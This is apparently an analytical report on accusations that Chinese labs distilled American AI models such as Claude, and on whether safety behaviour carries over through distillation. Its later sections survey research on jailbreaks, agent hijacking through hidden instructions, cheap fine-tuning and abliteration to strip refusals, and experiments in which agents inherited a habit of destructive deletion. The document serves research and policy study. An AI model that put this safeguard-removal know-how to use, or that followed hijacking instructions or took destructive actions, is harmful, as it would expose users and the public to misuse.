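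Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to offering evidence with his remark about finding "watermarks" of American models. As quoted by Asia Times, he was referring to "many of the Chinese models" and did not mention K3. He also did not explain what the watermarks were. If he meant statistical marks of the kind that Sander and colleagues studied, this would be the strongest evidence anyone has claimed to have, and officials could publish the error rate without revealing the key. He may equally have meant something looser, such as models that use Claude's name or turns of phrase.

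K3 does sometimes call itself Claude. The AI Daily Brief mentions a user who asked it about the weather in New York and found it briefly identifying itself that way. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, the blogger mtslive calls this "obvious distillation". On the invented numbers above, it would be moderate evidence, but it would point to Claude in general rather than to Fable, since K3 could have picked up the name from any earlier Claude model.

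Moonshot's defenders have mostly argued from release dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic post by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, about Fable going public on 1 July and K3 launching on 15 July: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The gap depends on which Fable release is used. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, by the blogger ignacyr, puts it at 37 days, which would mean Fable was first released around 9 June.

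Both 15 and 37 days are far too short to train a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. K3's knowledge of the world reportedly stops in early 2026, which also suggests that most of its training came before Fable. But distillation usually happens near the end of training. At the rate Anthropic says Moonshot was querying Claude that summer, 15 days would yield nearly 4 million exchanges, several times as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its small models. Fifteen days would be very tight for collecting and filtering the data and then training and testing the model, and 37 days less so. Given these dates, Fable cannot be the source of most of K3's ability, but it could have contributed late in training.

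Before Kratsios's accusation, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed to the model "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. He cited K3's results, which were close to those of the best closed models, and its design innovations, which Moonshot says made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily cited Lambert's essay in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (胡, 2026), along with a comment by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who described K3 as a large original architecture built from scratch. The Information quotes a similar view from Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena leaderboards, where K3 had beaten Fable at one kind of coding.

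These arguments are stronger evidence that Moonshot is a capable laboratory than that it did not distil. A company can design an original network and still train it on the output of another company's model. Beating Fable on a coding leaderboard does not rule out having learned from it, because, as Lambert's essay itself notes, a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Some of the experts Shen quotes argue instead that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. If they are right, distillation might not be theft, but that has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it.

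K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than its coding ability would suggest. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats such gaps as a possible sign of distillation. Fable refuses many cyber requests, so a model distilled from it would have few examples to learn from. However, K3 would have the same gap if its developer had left cyberattacks out of the training data.

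The blogger thezvi takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, calling distillation from Claude, probably in large part from Fable, "clearly part of the story" but "clearly nothing close to the whole story". This judgement rests on incentives and timing, since Moonshot would have reason to distil even if it helped only a little. The blogger also notes that, in a preliminary estimate, K3's overall score on a broad capability index falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. There is therefore no sudden jump that would need distillation from Fable to explain it, although copying may have contributed to the trend all along.

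Based on public information, it seems likely that K3 learned something from Claude models. The claim that Fable in particular was an important source depends on information the US government has not released.

### The September advisory

The US government's fullest account so far is a joint advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued on 8 September 2026. The three agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

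| Company | Period alleged | Main teachers alleged | Purpose alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and 16 others | Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation in its models |
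| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies valued the data but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what the companies were doing. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction.

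This document is unusually specific for public intelligence about who took what and how. It describes premium subscriptions bought in bulk for teams of developers to share, and software that reroutes requests when a provider blocks one route. Some of this would be hard to learn from a provider's logs alone, which suggests that the agencies have sources inside or close to the companies. If so, they have good reason not to reveal them. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot state which teacher model's data trained which student model without giving account records or model tests that a reader could check.

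Some details in the agencies' account are reasons for caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the teachers they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. It later updated both models, and the agencies may mean the updates, but they do not distinguish the versions. Moonshot's 18 alleged teachers include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. They also include one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These details do not refute the main allegation, but they suggest someone compiled the lists in a hurry.

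The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' own accusations. According to SecureWorld, it cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and includes a detail Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Where the agencies are repeating Anthropic, the advisory is not additional evidence.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the July accusations by complaining of a lack of "any actual evidence", pointing to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and asserting that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). It gave no evidence for that assertion. After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on Washington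 to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) observes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that this reply addresses none of the claims about particular companies, and that the companies had not publicly rebutted them either.

The six companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little whether or not it did what the agencies allege. But the companies have training records that could settle the matter, and any of them could let an independent auditor examine those records.

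### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and a finding that a rival's cheap model was stolen would be worth a lot of money to them. Lambert argues that strong open-weight models sharply reduce the profit margins closed laboratories can expect, and the market-research firm IDC (2026) argues that restricting open models would protect incumbents from competition. Both companies also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over their training material, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. The agencies belong to an administration that was already campaigning against Chinese distillation.

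People on the other side have interests too. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong when Kratsios accused it, and Lambert has spent years building open models. But the accusers hold the account records, and outsiders have to take their word for what is in them. The accusers' motives would matter much less if an independent body had access to those records, or if there were a published watermark test that anyone could repeat.

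### Renamed models and the products built on them

Tracing a model gets harder after its release because other companies host, adapt and rename it. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. Developers can then build it into products whose users never see the name Kimi.

The Composer 2 case shows how much of this tracing depends on people volunteering information. Users noticed that Cursor, an American company, had built this coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but outsiders know it for certain only because both companies then confirmed it. Moonshot added that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company.

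Without those statements, outsiders would have had little evidence that Composer 2 derived from K2.5. Composer 2's weights are private, so outsiders could not compare them with K2.5's public weights. Testing the models' outputs might have worked, but Cursor had used about three quarters of the total computing for further training, which may have removed much of the resemblance. Asking the model its name would have been the least reliable method, since a developer can change the answer with a line of instructions. The US agencies allege that MiniMax used such instructions to try to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

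Licences can force some disclosure. K2.5's licence requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Smaller companies can rename the model without disclosing its origin. A company that negotiates its own agreement with Moonshot, as Cursor may have done, could have different terms. K3's licence also requires businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Moonshot should therefore know who its large hosts are, though nobody else has to be told.

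Composer 2 may also have a longer ancestry than either company described. Moonshot built K2.5 by training Kimi K2 further, and the US agencies allege that Moonshot trained K2 on data from GPT-4o. If the agencies are right, Composer 2, an American coding product, descends in part from an American closed model through two Chinese models. Moonshot has declared that K2.5 derives from K2, and Cursor has admitted that Composer 2 derives from K2.5, but the only public support for the link between GPT-4o and K2 is the agencies' allegation.

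## Whether safety behaviour is copied along with capability

The argument's second premise is that a closed model's safeguards stay behind when someone copies its capabilities. In its February post, Anthropic cites no experiment for its claim that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but there are four separate reasons why it might be true:

1. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so the model's answers don't contain them.
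2. The copier chooses the questions, and someone who asks only for help with code will get few refusals to learn from.
3. The copier can delete any refusals from the collected answers before training on them.
4. A student that already refuses harmful requests may become worse at it during further training, even if the training data is harmless.

The first reason is beyond dispute. The second and third depend on the copier's intent, because a laboratory that wanted Claude's refusals could send it harmful requests and keep the replies. The fourth would apply even to a well-meaning copier, and researchers have tested it many times.

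### Learning from answers that contain no refusals

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which a model rarely has reason to refuse. A student model might still learn some of its teacher's caution from harmless answers. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a similar possibility in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger and to behave normally otherwise, then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions.

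Students trained only on the teachers' text refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, compared with 0.75% before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities refused 57.5%. The researchers also trained some teachers on school science questions, and this knowledge passed through text in some cases. The smallest student's score on a science test rose from 50% to 57% after it learned from one of these teachers, but fell to 49% when it learned from an ordinary teacher instead. The two students from Google's Gemma family gained almost nothing.

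This supports the premise for a copier who sees only text, since the students picked up some ability but not the refusals. Like the triggered refusals, ordinary ones appear only for certain requests. But refusing because of an arbitrary trigger is an isolated habit, whereas refusing to help with a weapon may be connected to much else that a model does. The students were also small, with at most 4 billion weights.

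### Refusals that weaken during further training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence for the fourth reason in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on harmless instructions, then tested them with 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. An OpenAI model had written the answers in Alpaca, so this training was close to a small distillation from a closed model. Mixing in 500 safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples worked no better.

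A student model can lose safety behaviour during distillation even when its teacher refuses harmful requests well. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to distil teachers into students, all of which had already had refusal training. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 12% to 40% for a small Llama model and from 18% to 31% for a Qwen model. On another set, it rose from 16% to 51% for a Gemma model. These were the largest changes, and on two other tests no distilled student exceeded 11%. When the training data was in a different format, the Gemma model's rate rose only to 19%, though the Llama model's still reached 30%, so developers can avoid some of the damage if they check for it.

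The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are a more realistic case, because DeepSeek was trying to transfer advanced reasoning rather than run a safety experiment. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, with the version DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, with R1 and OpenAI's closed o3-mini for comparison.

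| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 after distillation | R1 (the teacher) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a tool for running code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Targeted phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

Safety fell on all four tests. On the first, second and fourth, it fell by only a few points from an already poor level. On the third, the drop was large, and the distilled model ended up much closer to R1 than to the model it was before distillation. It may have lost the effect of Meta's refusal training, or it may have learned R1's more permissive behaviour, and this comparison cannot separate the two. A model distilled from Claude would be learning from a stricter model than R1, so these results may not apply to it. Zhou and colleagues also found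 that the distilled model's unsafe answers tended to be more useful to the person asking, because the model was more capable.

Results from a Chinese-language test are milder. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom compared all six R1-distilled models with the chat versions of the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. Four were worse at recognising risky content, by 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points, and two were better. On average, the refusal rate barely changed, from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. That drop came from models that had been weak to begin with, while the two that had given no harmful answers gave a few after distillation.

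The two studies tested different things. Much of the Chinese test concerns discrimination and prohibited values, which R1's developers had reason to care about, while the largest fall in Zhou's results came from a test of computer misuse. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that the effect of distillation varied with the behaviour tested. Its distilled reasoning models agreed with stereotypes more often than ordinary chat models (10.5% against 4.9%) but leaked personal information less often in one privacy test (5% against 22%).

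### Copying refusals on purpose

A developer that wants its student model to refuse some requests can include refusals in the training data. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that patterns in how reasoning models refuse carried over to a Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. In a Llama model distilled from R1, however, refusals were shallow, and whether the model refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision whether to refuse developed more gradually. One possible explanation, according to the study, is that a student can copy the form of deliberation without its full function.

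Models trained to imitate safe answers can therefore remain vulnerable to attack. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that attack success rates against R1's distilled models remained high after they were trained on R1's own safe responses. The final answers were safe, but the reasoning before them often contained risky patterns, such as not considering safety at all, and the distilled models learned those too. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

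*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training student models on a teacher's safe replies, which was meant to prevent jailbreaks, made some of them easier to jailbreak. Better data selection reversed this effect for a Llama model and a Qwen model and reduced it for a Gemma model. All three still lost some ability in mathematics.

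Other attempts worked better. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1-distilled model gained 25.3% on safety tests after training on data from a Qwen model, though its reasoning became notably worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, and the students learned its safety behaviour without its habit of refusing harmless requests. Distillation can teach refusals, but the developer has to intend this, choose the data carefully and test the result.

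### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can learn more than its training data contains, contrary to the assumption behind the experiments described so far. In their best-known experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

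The effect mostly depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training has then moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small step of training the student to match the teacher changes its weights by

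$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. If the two models have different bases, the same position in each set of weights does something different, and the calculation no longer applies.

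This gives only the direction of the change, which may be too small to matter. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the standard instructions from its training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

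Weakened refusals can spread in a similar way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teacher models to varying degrees and trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. Each student had the same base model as its teacher. With the most compromised teachers, the attack success rate reached 60% for a Qwen student and 33% for a Llama-2 student, compared with 6% and 2% for students of unaltered teachers. Milder weakening barely transferred to Llama-2 students. One complied with 5% of harmful requests, although its teacher complied with 45%.

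In Mansurov's result, by contrast, triggered refusals did not pass through text at all. The results probably differ because a broad change in a model alters its wording almost everywhere, while a rule that applies only to certain requests leaves other answers unchanged. Mansurov and colleagues also suggest this explanation. König's teachers were in their weakened state even while they wrote the harmless answers.

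In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting files and accounts over archiving or suspending them. The teacher then worked through tasks that did not call for deletion, and the researchers removed every example that mentioned deletion. They trained student models on the remaining examples and tested them on ambiguous tasks where either choice was possible.

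| Model | Chose a destructive action first, in a single step | Destroyed something, when actions were carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

A second model checked the filtered data for hints of deletion and found one problem in 1,200 examples. Removing that example did not reduce the transfer. Results on the single-step test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Like the refusals Mansurov studied, a habit that depended on a trigger did not carry over.

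Dang and colleagues also tried a Llama teacher with a Qwen student, which is closer to one company copying another's model. The average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6%. This is weak evidence that unwanted behaviour can transfer between model families. All these students were trained with LoRA, so Nief's doubts apply too.

Claude and Kimi come from different companies and almost certainly have different base models, so there is little reason to expect Claude's caution, or any hidden flaw in Claude, to pass to Kimi through Claude's answers about code. The danger is greater among open-weight models that share a base. If someone uses a copy with weakened refusals to write training data for the others, they could inherit the weakness even if the data looks harmless.

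### What government testers found in DeepSeek's models

In September 2025 the US government's model tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

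CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

A difference this large is unlikely to be an accident of the tests, but the tests did not compare copied models with otherwise similar original ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it could have done so only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because GPT-5 and Claude are closed. The closed models may have had protections on their developers' servers that DeepSeek's lacked. NIST's summary gives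 a single figure for the American models, so it does not show how gpt-oss did alone. Hijacking also differs from misuse because it harms the agent's own user, and models need separate training to resist it.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation tested V4 Pro in April 2026 for capability and cost only, so it did not revisit these findings. It placed the model about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). NIST's list of CAISI publications showed no later DeepSeek evaluation as of early December 2026.

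Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, of the safety organisation FAR.AI, report in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request they put to it directly, but complied with 98–100% of them under three jailbreaks. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model. V4 Pro had therefore learned to refuse from somewhere, but DeepSeek had either not tried or not managed to make those refusals withstand a known attack.

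GLM-5.2, a model from another accused company, Z.ai, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under public jailbreaks, and that no public hijacking attack succeeded against it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. It never refused any of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, while the American models had their server-side protections switched on.

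### Not inherited, never added, or removed

An open-weight model can lack a safeguard because copying did not transfer it from the closed model, because the new developer never added one, or because somebody removed it after release. Testing the model exactly as its developer published it rules out the third cause. Distinguishing between the first two would require earlier versions of the model, which developers rarely publish.

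A model's failure to inherit refusals matters in practice only if its developer also fails to add them. Adding them can take little training data. After measuring the R1-distilled models, Zhang and colleagues trained them and R1 itself on about 50,000 examples that combined safety with step-by-step reasoning, a sixteenth of the number DeepSeek had used to distil R1 into the six small models. On the Chinese test, the refusal rate rose by about 18 percentage points without a significant loss in reasoning, and China Unicom published the safer versions for anyone to use.

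The cause of the gap affects which remedy could work. A safety standard for new releases might make a laboratory train its models to refuse harmful requests, but defences against distillation would not.

### Copied or original, open or closed

Anthropic's warning concerns models that learned from a closed model and that anyone can download. Comparing models with both traits, only one or neither would show which trait matters more for safeguards. The closest available comparison is *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the security company Superagent carried out for Ubicloud, a cloud provider. Superagent first gave each model standard tests, scored out of 100, of whether it refuses harmful requests. An AI attacker then generated 24 attacks against each model's refusals, 12 with direct requests and 12 with jailbreaks, adapting as it went.

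| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Claude Opus 4.8: refusal score 98.5; 2 of 24 attacks succeeded | Nemotron 3 Ultra: 98.0; 10 of 24 |
| **Allegedly copied** | No comparable test | Kimi K2.6: 98.1; 11 of 24. DeepSeek V4 Pro: 84.4; 18 of 24 |

Kimi and NVIDIA's Nemotron had almost the same results, although only Kimi's developer has been accused of copying. The difference between Kimi and DeepSeek, whose developers have both been accused, was larger. Judging by these results, an accusation of copying is a poor guide to how well a developer's model refuses. Whether the model is open or closed is a better guide, since all three open-weight models did much worse than Claude under adaptive attack.

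The samples are very small, and the attacker would choose different attacks if the test were repeated. The study also counted an attack as successful when harmful material appeared only in the model's written reasoning, which probably favours Claude, because its developer shows customers less of that reasoning. Claude is the only closed model in the comparison, and it comes from a company that invests heavily in safety. The study suggests that Claude did better mainly because of protections around the model, but it did not test this.

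A model's originality is also a matter of degree. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train its V3 base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it did not include them on purpose. Any developer that trains on recent web pages will pick up some of the same material.

It is easy to imagine a model that fits the empty cell. Closed developers already distil their own large models into smaller ones and sell access to them with the same classifiers and account checks. Cursor's Composer 2, whose weights are private, may be another example, if the US agencies are right that Kimi K2 learned from GPT-4o. A copied model can have every deployment safeguard its new developer is willing to run, as long as the weights stay on that developer's servers.

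So openness and the developer's effort on refusals explain the missing safeguards better than copying does. Copying can still make their absence more harmful by making the model more capable. If Claude's answers advanced Kimi by several months, Moonshot released that extra capability with only Kimi's own refusals to guard against misuse.

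## How easily safeguards are removed from open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the model's refusals are usually the main safeguard left. The argument's third premise is that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove those refusals. Researchers have done so with one model after another since 2023, for a few hundred dollars or less, and most of the altered models seemed to keep nearly all of their ability. Not everyone can do this themselves, because the largest models take a lot of hardware to run and a clumsy removal can ruin a model. But someone who can't do the work can often download a model that somebody else has already altered.

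### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model gets most of its knowledge from the enormous amount of text its developer first trains it on. Refusal training comes later and changes the model much less. It teaches the model to respond differently to certain requests but leaves in place the knowledge of chemistry or programming needed to answer them.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured where in an answer this adjustment falls. At each position $t$, the researchers compared the probabilities of a model that had undergone safety training with those of the base model it came from:

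$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$D_t$ is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that a student model minimises in distillation. In both Llama and Gemma models, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Training had mostly taught the models to open with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such openings, so they can complete the rest. When the researchers forced base models to open with the same phrases, the models also looked much safer, although nobody had trained them to refuse.

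Refusals also seem to depend on small parts of a network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews research that traced them in Llama models to 50 attention heads, components that relate one part of a text to another. Other work in the review attributes over 90% of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5% of a model's neurons, and in a 2026 result a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. These findings suggest that someone who can inspect and change the weights might need to alter only a small part of them to remove the safeguards. However, they come from different experiments and don't show that every model has a single component controlling refusals, located in the same place.

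Models that lost their refusals by accident provide further evidence that the knowledge remains. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after harmless training, a simple test of a model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the model had become more willing to answer the harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models three times each on Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Refusals weakened in all 21 cases, and the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 percentage points. Datasets of narrower tasks mostly had little effect. Training all of a model's weights, rather than a small add-on, weakened refusals more, leaving models that complied with 41–84% of harmful requests. Deliberate training can weaken refusals further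 still.

Having a private copy of the model helps an attacker as much as the shallowness of the safety training does. The attacker can make a hundred attempts and keep the best result, and the developer cannot monitor the work or undo it with a later patch.

Removing safeguards also costs far less than developing the model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) note in *BadLlama* that Meta hired over 350 people for just one step of the safety training of its Llama 2 chat models, and tested the models for several months. They estimate that the computing to train the 13-billion-weight version cost about $553,000. They undid its safety training for less than $200, under 1/2,700 of that amount.

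### Three ways past a refusal

An attacker can jailbreak a model by writing an input that gets it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing the weights. An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing, or find the internal features that produce refusals and edit them directly, a technique often called "abliteration".

Retraining and editing are both ways to remove safeguards. The resulting model answers plain requests, whereas a user has to apply a jailbreak to each request separately.

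### What removal has cost

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a single graphics processor to remove refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). By early 2025, researchers at FAR.AI had done the same to one of DeepSeek's reasoning models (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Illusory Safety*, 2025).

| Year and study | Model | Cost | Refusals of harmful requests | General ability afterwards |
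|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion weights | Under $200 | 99.03% before, 2.11% after | Slightly worse on most of eight benchmarks |
| 2023, Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | Under $200 | About 1% after | Retained on two benchmarks |
| 2025, Murphy and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion weights | Not given | Almost 100% before, "very little" after | Answers typically detailed; no benchmark scores |

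The 2.11% comes from a crude test in which Gade and colleagues sent the model 520 harmful instructions and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry". A useless answer without such a phrase would have counted as compliance. They therefore wrote a second test of 783 requests and hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The altered model followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. Another evaluator rated its answers as moderately to very helpful. The two tests agree, which makes the result fairly solid for a model of that generation.

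For the DeepSeek result, Murphy and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, not R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. The model's refusal rate before retraining also looks oddly high beside Zhou and colleagues' finding that under half of its responses were safe on each of four other tests. The likely explanation is that Murphy's requests were more openly harmful.

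Removing safeguards can also damage a model. In Murphy's experiment, one altered version refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness. An automatic grader rated it above the version the researchers chose to report, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and answered much worse. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a removal has succeeded, unless someone also tests the altered model's abilities.

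The cost of removing safeguards fell quickly in the early years. *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from Meta's next generation of models for less than $0.50 at 8 billion weights and less than $2.50 at 70 billion. Nine months earlier, Lermen and colleagues had needed a budget of up to $200 for a model with 70 billion weights. Newer techniques took one minute on the smaller model and 30 minutes on the larger one. According to *Badllama 3*, the computing time required fell from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

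By that point, further savings hardly matter, because somebody who would spend $2.50 on removing safeguards would probably spend $200. The skill required may deter people more than the price, but it has fallen too. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but became much more accessible and popular in the months before May 2026.

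### Whether newer and larger models resist

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that safeguards were not uniformly harder to remove from newer open-weight models, although developers had had several years to respond. It compared five pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families, each pairing a recent release with its predecessor. Every model was subject to the same number of removal attempts and the same limit on changes to its behaviour.

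The result could overstate or understate how easily safeguards can be removed. The study capped how much each edited model could differ from the original at the first token of its answers, but this did not guarantee that the model kept its abilities, so some successful removals may have produced worse models. A model that kept its safeguards under one technique within a fixed number of attempts might lose them under another technique or after more attempts. The study advises treating any apparent resistance as specific to the pair of models, method, budget and measure tested.

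The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models* (2026) reports a broader test in which the university's researchers, working with FAR.AI, defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried.

Model size is a more serious obstacle than it was in 2023. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up as much space as one in gpt-oss-120b, the file would be about 1,500 gigabytes. Running it would take roughly two dozen processors of the kind that gpt-oss-120b needs only one of. Renting them would cost about $50 an hour at the $2 per processor assumed earlier, and retraining the model would need more processors. That rules out most people working at home, but not a company or a well-funded criminal group.

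Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, the US military academy. Once somebody with enough hardware has altered such a model, they can offer it to customers over the internet. Hadley writes that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but that the process is uncertain at that scale and often makes the model worse. Shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, he wrote that it was not publicly known whether removal would work on the newest models of that size.

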